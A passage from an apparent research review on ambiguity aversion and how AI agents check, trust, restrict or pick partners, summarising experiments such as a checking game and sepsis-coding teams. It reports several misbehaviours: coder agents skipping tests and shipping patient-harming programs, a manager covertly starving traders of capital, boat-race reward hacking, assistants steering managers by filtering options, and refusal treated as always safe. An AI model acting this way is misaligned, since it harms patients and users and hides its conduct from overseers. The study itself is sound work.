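| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

Four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 percent when the scripted player was reliable. GPT-5.4 mini checked little to begin with, and Chen gives conflicting accounts of whether its drop was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked.

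These figures count checks of every teammate. Even without memory, GPT-5.1 directed only 7 percent of its checks at the scripted player and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 3 percent, so most of the drop in their checks came from no longer checking copies of themselves. Their behavior therefore reflects the whole team's record more than one partner's.

Chen concludes that an early failure holds back trust. That is true of most of the models, but Sonnet checked no more after an early failure than it did with a perfect teammate. Failures also changed whom the models checked. After a single failure, GPT-5.1 raised the scripted player's share of its checks from 7 to 48 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it from 3 to 28 percent. The two Claude models still spread their checks across the team after one failure, but after two in a row they directed more than half at the scripted player.

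When the scripted player failed twice after three reliable games, Opus and Sonnet started checking more again, at 2.51 and 2.87 checks per game. Sonnet directed 57 percent of its checks at the culprit when the failures came in the first and second games, but 24 percent when they came in the first and fifth. Chen suggests that the models carry forward a compressed account of earlier games, in which two failures in a row make a partner seem unreliable. Another possibility is that models checking less by the fifth game had fewer conflicting answers to help them trace the failure.

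Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score in every version of the game. With a perfect teammate, its checks cost each copy about 1.9 of its four coins, but the copies kept only 0.86 on average because so many died. In the versions with failures, 99 percent of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. Chen therefore warns against requiring AI agents to check each other as much as possible. The warning applies where delay is harmful, as the game was designed to make it. The samples were also small, with five runs per model for the perfect teammate and ten for each pattern of failures.

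### Learning about reliability

An ambiguity-averse player would check a teammate with a good record less, because the record narrows the range of error rates the player has to consider. But a player who doesn't mind ambiguity would also check less as the record improved.

Suppose a check costs one coin and relying on a wrong answer costs four, so checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 25 percent. An ordinary learner who starts by thinking all error rates are equally likely will estimate the chance of an error at $1/(n+2)$ after seeing $n$ correct answers. Suppose an ambiguity-averse player considers any chance of error from 0 to $2/(n+2)$ possible and acts on the highest.

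| Correct answers seen | Ordinary learner's estimate | Ambiguity-averse player's range | Pessimistic learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 to 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 20% | 0 to 40% | 40% |
| 7 | 11% | 0 to 22% | 22% |

The ordinary learner stops checking after three correct answers and the ambiguity-averse player after seven. The pessimistic learner in the last column starts as if it had already seen two errors and makes the same choices as the ambiguity-averse player. Comparing a model with its memoryless version can't distinguish these players, because all three check more when they have no record.

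Chen accepts that the models may partly be updating their estimates of a teammate's reliability. A better test would vary only the ambiguity, by telling a model either that a teammate is right 80 percent of the time or that it is right somewhere between 60 and 100 percent of the time. With the costs above, an ambiguity-averse model would check only the teammate described by the range. Offering the model bets for and against a correct answer could then rule out pessimism as the explanation.

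Gemini 2.5 Flash looks the most cautious, but ambiguity aversion explains its behavior poorly. It kept checking after a long run of correct answers, when little ambiguity was left, so the checking looks more like a habit that evidence didn't change.

### Choosing whom to work with

If ambiguity-averse players prefer partners they know, an AI agent might prefer a copy of itself. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether similarity makes models more cooperative. Nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading a score from 0 to 100 percent for how similar they were to the other player.

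With no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. In six models, cooperation rose with the similarity score, from never at 0 percent to always by somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and GPT-4o mixed the two actions at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its highest cooperation rate, 70 percent, at a score of 80 percent and stopped cooperating at higher scores.

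Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would do the same as they did, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. If the score is $b$, cooperating is worth $2b$ and defecting is worth 1, so the model should cooperate once the score passes 50 percent. A maxmin player who thought the score might be 20 points too high would wait until it passed 70 percent. A player who just subtracted 20 points from the score would do the same, so a late switch to cooperation isn't evidence of ambiguity aversion.

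Kundu and colleagues told the models that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. A maxmin player should then have defected, because defecting guaranteed a payoff of at least 1, but Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores supposedly based on coin tosses or die rolls, although an ambiguity-averse player should be wary of such weak evidence about a partner.

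Models may also overestimate how similar a partner is to them. After reading another model's answers and explanations, they usually judged it very similar to themselves, even on a difficult exam where the two models' answers often differed. An AI agent that makes this mistake may greatly underestimate the ambiguity about what its partner will do.

None of these models could choose a partner. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose one of six candidates to work with on a task. The candidates differed only in their short personality descriptions, and the researchers told the model that all six were equally capable. When the model was given no personality of its own, it chose the conscientious candidate 69 percent of the time. For creative tasks, it always chose the imaginative one.

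Wang and colleagues then gave the choosing model one of five personalities. It picked the candidate with the same personality in 11.1 percent of 225 trials, compared with 16.7 percent expected by chance and 20 percent if it had chosen as it did without a personality. Conscientious choosers accounted for nearly all of the shortfall from 20 percent. They chose another conscientious partner only 29 percent of the time, and their stated reason was often that someone different would supply what they lacked.

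These models showed no preference for their own kind, but the experiment didn't vary how much information they had about each candidate. The conscientious candidate, described as one that "reliably finishes what it starts", may have been popular because the models prefer predictable partners. Yet the model always chose the imaginative candidate for creative work, despite a warning that it might wander from the goal.

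A more direct test would have an AI agent choose between a contractor with 70 successes in 100 jobs and a newcomer with 4 in 5. The ordinary learner described above would expect success rates of about 70 and 71 percent and slightly prefer the newcomer. The ambiguity-averse player would compare the lowest rates, about 69 and 57 percent, and choose the familiar contractor.

### Why teams of AI agents check less

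In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found less checking in a setting where ambiguity aversion would predict more. They asked either one AI agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. In the teams, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another.

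A coder in such a team knows less about the finished program than an AI agent working alone, and so has more reason to test it. But teams running Anthropic's Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data or discover that it would harm patients. When they did discover the harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. The share of sepsis cases their programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

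Across all five models, a single AI agent caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team did. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was smaller, and the same behaviors consistently helped explain it only for Opus 4.7.

One thorough test protects everyone, much as one neighbor's repairs protect both neighbors in the levee example. These coders seem to have left the testing to others, as optimistic neighbors would leave the repairs.

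They may also simply have been following instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues found that AI agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned tasks even when they saw harm they would have dealt with if working alone. Asking them to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions emphasized safety. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, did help. Teams with such a safety lead caught 26 percentage points more of the cases than ordinary teams, and 32 points more if the manager also wrote a safety specification.

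The two experiments on checking are compatible. In Chen's game, checking was one of three permitted moves and could save the checker's own life. In the sepsis teams, checking meant stepping outside an assigned task. The researchers also recorded whether anyone tested the joint product, not whether a coder doubted a particular partner. Together, the experiments suggest that permission and responsibility affect how much AI agents monitor, whatever their attitude to ambiguity.

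Models also differ in whether they will give up a reward to check something for a teammate's benefit. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), an AI agent could do this to find out which option was unsafe and warn a teammate. GPT-5.6 Sol did so every time, Claude Opus 4.8 did so 90 percent of the time, and Fable 5 did so 27 percent of the time.

The researchers then used an automated method to improve the models' instructions. The new instructions led Muse Spark 1.1 to assume that the most attractive option was the unsafe one, and it almost stopped paying for information. Its team succeeded every time while that assumption held and failed every time once the researchers reversed the pattern. A player who stops checking a familiar partner runs the same risk if the partner changes.

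### Whether AI agents restrict their partners

Experimenters have rarely given AI agents a chance to restrict a partner. The closest example is the simulated trading firm in *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026). The firm ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and its AI manager reviewed two traders and divided 2.0 units of capital between them. Giving a trader less capital is a mild form of restriction because it limits the damage the trader can do.

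The manager gave one trader an average of 0.55 units more than the other when the firm's founder attached no consequences to the traders' ranking, and 0.85 units more when the founder did. The manager explicitly threatened a trader's capital in only 0.3 percent of its messages, so someone who read only the messages would have missed the restriction. But the experiment varied the founder's instructions, not the traders' predictability, so it doesn't test whether ambiguity leads to restriction.

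Other experiments let AI agents punish each other, which lowers the payoff from an action but doesn't prevent it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), players chose each round between a group that allowed punishment, where a player could spend one token to take three from another, and a group that didn't. Agents might join the first group because they want protection from partners they can't predict, or because they expect others to free-ride.

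Punishment doesn't seem to work on AI agents as it does on people. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the chance to punish raised people's final contributions to a shared pot by about 12 tokens out of 20. Among AI agents, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. An AI agent that knew this would have little reason to pay to punish an AI partner, though it might still value a ban that the partner couldn't break.

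### Withdrawing, hedging or asking

An AI agent that can monitor or restrict its partner may still have a better option. Suppose partner B cooperates between 30 and 80 percent of the time, and the agent gets 10 if B cooperates, 0 if B doesn't, and 4 from its outside option. Inspecting B reduces the agent's payoff by 1. Restricting B also reduces it by 1, but raises B's lowest rate of cooperation from 30 to 60 percent. The agent could instead ask someone who knows B's exact rate, which reduces the payoff by 0.2 because of the delay, or hedge by giving B half the work and using the outside option for the rest. The last column gives equal weight to the two ends of B's range.

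| What the AI agent does | Value under the maxmin rule | Value with no ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with B unprotected | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Withdraws | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gives B half the work | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| Asks about B first | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Inspects B's work | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Restricts B | 5.0 | 6.0 |

At these prices, the maxmin AI agent restricts B, while the agent with no ambiguity aversion inspects B's work. If inspection and restriction each cost 2.5, the maxmin agent withdraws and the other asks. Ambiguity aversion leads to safeguards only if they are cheap enough. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, expects AI agents to negotiate and verify agreements at much lower cost than people can, so safeguards may become cheaper.

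Withdrawal by an AI agent isn't always a sign of ambiguity aversion. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play a user, a developer and a regulator. In one version, a user who adopted the developer's AI system got a payoff of 4 if it was safe and 0.8 if it wasn't, while a user who refused got nothing. Even a maxmin user, who judges each choice by its worst outcome, would adopt the system. Yet GPT-4o tended to refuse as the user when regulation was expensive.

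Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's choices may reflect real-world data on how far people trust AI. If so, the model was copying human distrust in a game where distrust could only leave it worse off. They tested GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both now old models, and Mistral Large was the more pessimistic of the two.

### When the partner is a person

Results about AI teammates may not carry over to human partners. Chen's players were copies of one model and a script, and checking an answer meant solving a short arithmetic problem. An AI agent working for a person often can't check the person's judgment so easily. The person may also have the authority to overrule the agent, switch it off or change its instructions.

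Asking is also a better option with people, because the AI agent usually needs to know what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) note in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that an AI agent designed to estimate people's goals may value their input. A maxmin AI agent would value that input less if refusing the task were always safe, because it would see no value in information it expects only to confirm a refusal.

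An AI agent could also restrict a person by choosing which options to present, without banning anything. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the economists' distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. If an AI system proposes the options and describes the trade-offs, it may gain real authority even if a manager still approves every decision. For example, an ambiguity-averse purchasing assistant that lists only suppliers with long records limits the manager's choice.

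It is harder to judge whether training or values would prevent this. The sepsis experiment suggests that current models often keep to their assigned role, which would discourage them from restricting anyone without permission. But an assistant that draws up shortlists can exclude a supplier while staying within its role. To prevent this, developers would need to train AI agents to disclose what they exclude as well as to obey explicit limits.

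### When people face an opaque AI

People have the same problem with AI systems that AI agents have with unfamiliar partners. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a designer who specifies a reward for an AI system to a principal who writes an incomplete contract, because neither can foresee every situation. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets collecting points without finishing the race.

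In Carroll's terms, circling was an unknown action that earned the agent a bonus without giving the principal what it wanted. His remedy is to pay the agent a share of what the principal values. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a similar idea from property-rights theory, called selling the firm to the agent. For example, a company could reward a photo-tagging system for its effects on the whole business, including bad publicity, as well as for accurate tags. Both remedies require a measure of what the principal values, which designers often lack.

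They also draw on work by Holmström and Milgrom about jobs with several tasks. If a school pays teachers for test scores, teachers may neglect skills that tests don't measure, so a fixed salary can be better. Likewise, a strong reward for speed may make a self-driving car less considerate of other drivers. This reason for simpler rewards doesn't depend on ambiguity aversion. The problem arises because some tasks are easier to measure than others, even if the designer knows all the odds.

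Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's central proposal is that AI systems should be able to work out what the surrounding community would expect when a contract leaves something out. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box moved across a room, and a vase stands in the way. A human worker walks around it, because law and custom supply an implied term against breaking things, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't recommend writing a fixed list of norms into the robot, since in an emergency the boxes may matter more than the vase.

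The same ability would matter for an AI agent that is unsure what its partners will do. A person would usually know not to lock a colleague out of a shared file or read their messages, even if the instructions didn't mention either. An AI agent that assumes it may do anything its instructions don't forbid might do either as a precaution.

Later work develops the comparison with contracts. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that organizations screen models before adopting them and monitor them afterwards. Testing a model on a benchmark is like checking a supplier's background, and verifying its output before use is like inspecting the supplier's goods. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a trade-off in which letting an AI agent do more without approval reduces the need for monitoring but increases the losses from actions that the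 person would not have chosen.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) asks who should decide whether an AI agent may act through a user's account. If a shopping platform can shut out AI agents at will, a developer who has built one for it faces the hold-up problem. Giving control to the user, or letting certified agents in, changes who has an incentive to invest. Like the rest of this literature, the paper explains the demand for control through incentives and gaps in contracts, without assuming that anyone dislikes unknown odds.

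Experiments on how people treat opaque AI can't yet separate these causes. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against partners labeled as a human, a rule-based program or a language model. GPT-4 Turbo played under both AI labels, yet the labels affected how people cooperated. The researchers described the rule-based program as predictable, so the label may have changed how much ambiguity people saw, what they expected the partner to do, or both.

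*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a large experiment in which people trusted and cooperated less when they knew their partner was a language model. In Delle Foglie and colleagues' trust game, by contrast, people trusted a machine more than a human, but they knew the machine copied human choices. People may therefore be wary of AI partners mainly when they don't know what the partner will do. An experimenter could test this by telling one group of players how often the language model actually cooperates and seeing whether their distrust disappears.
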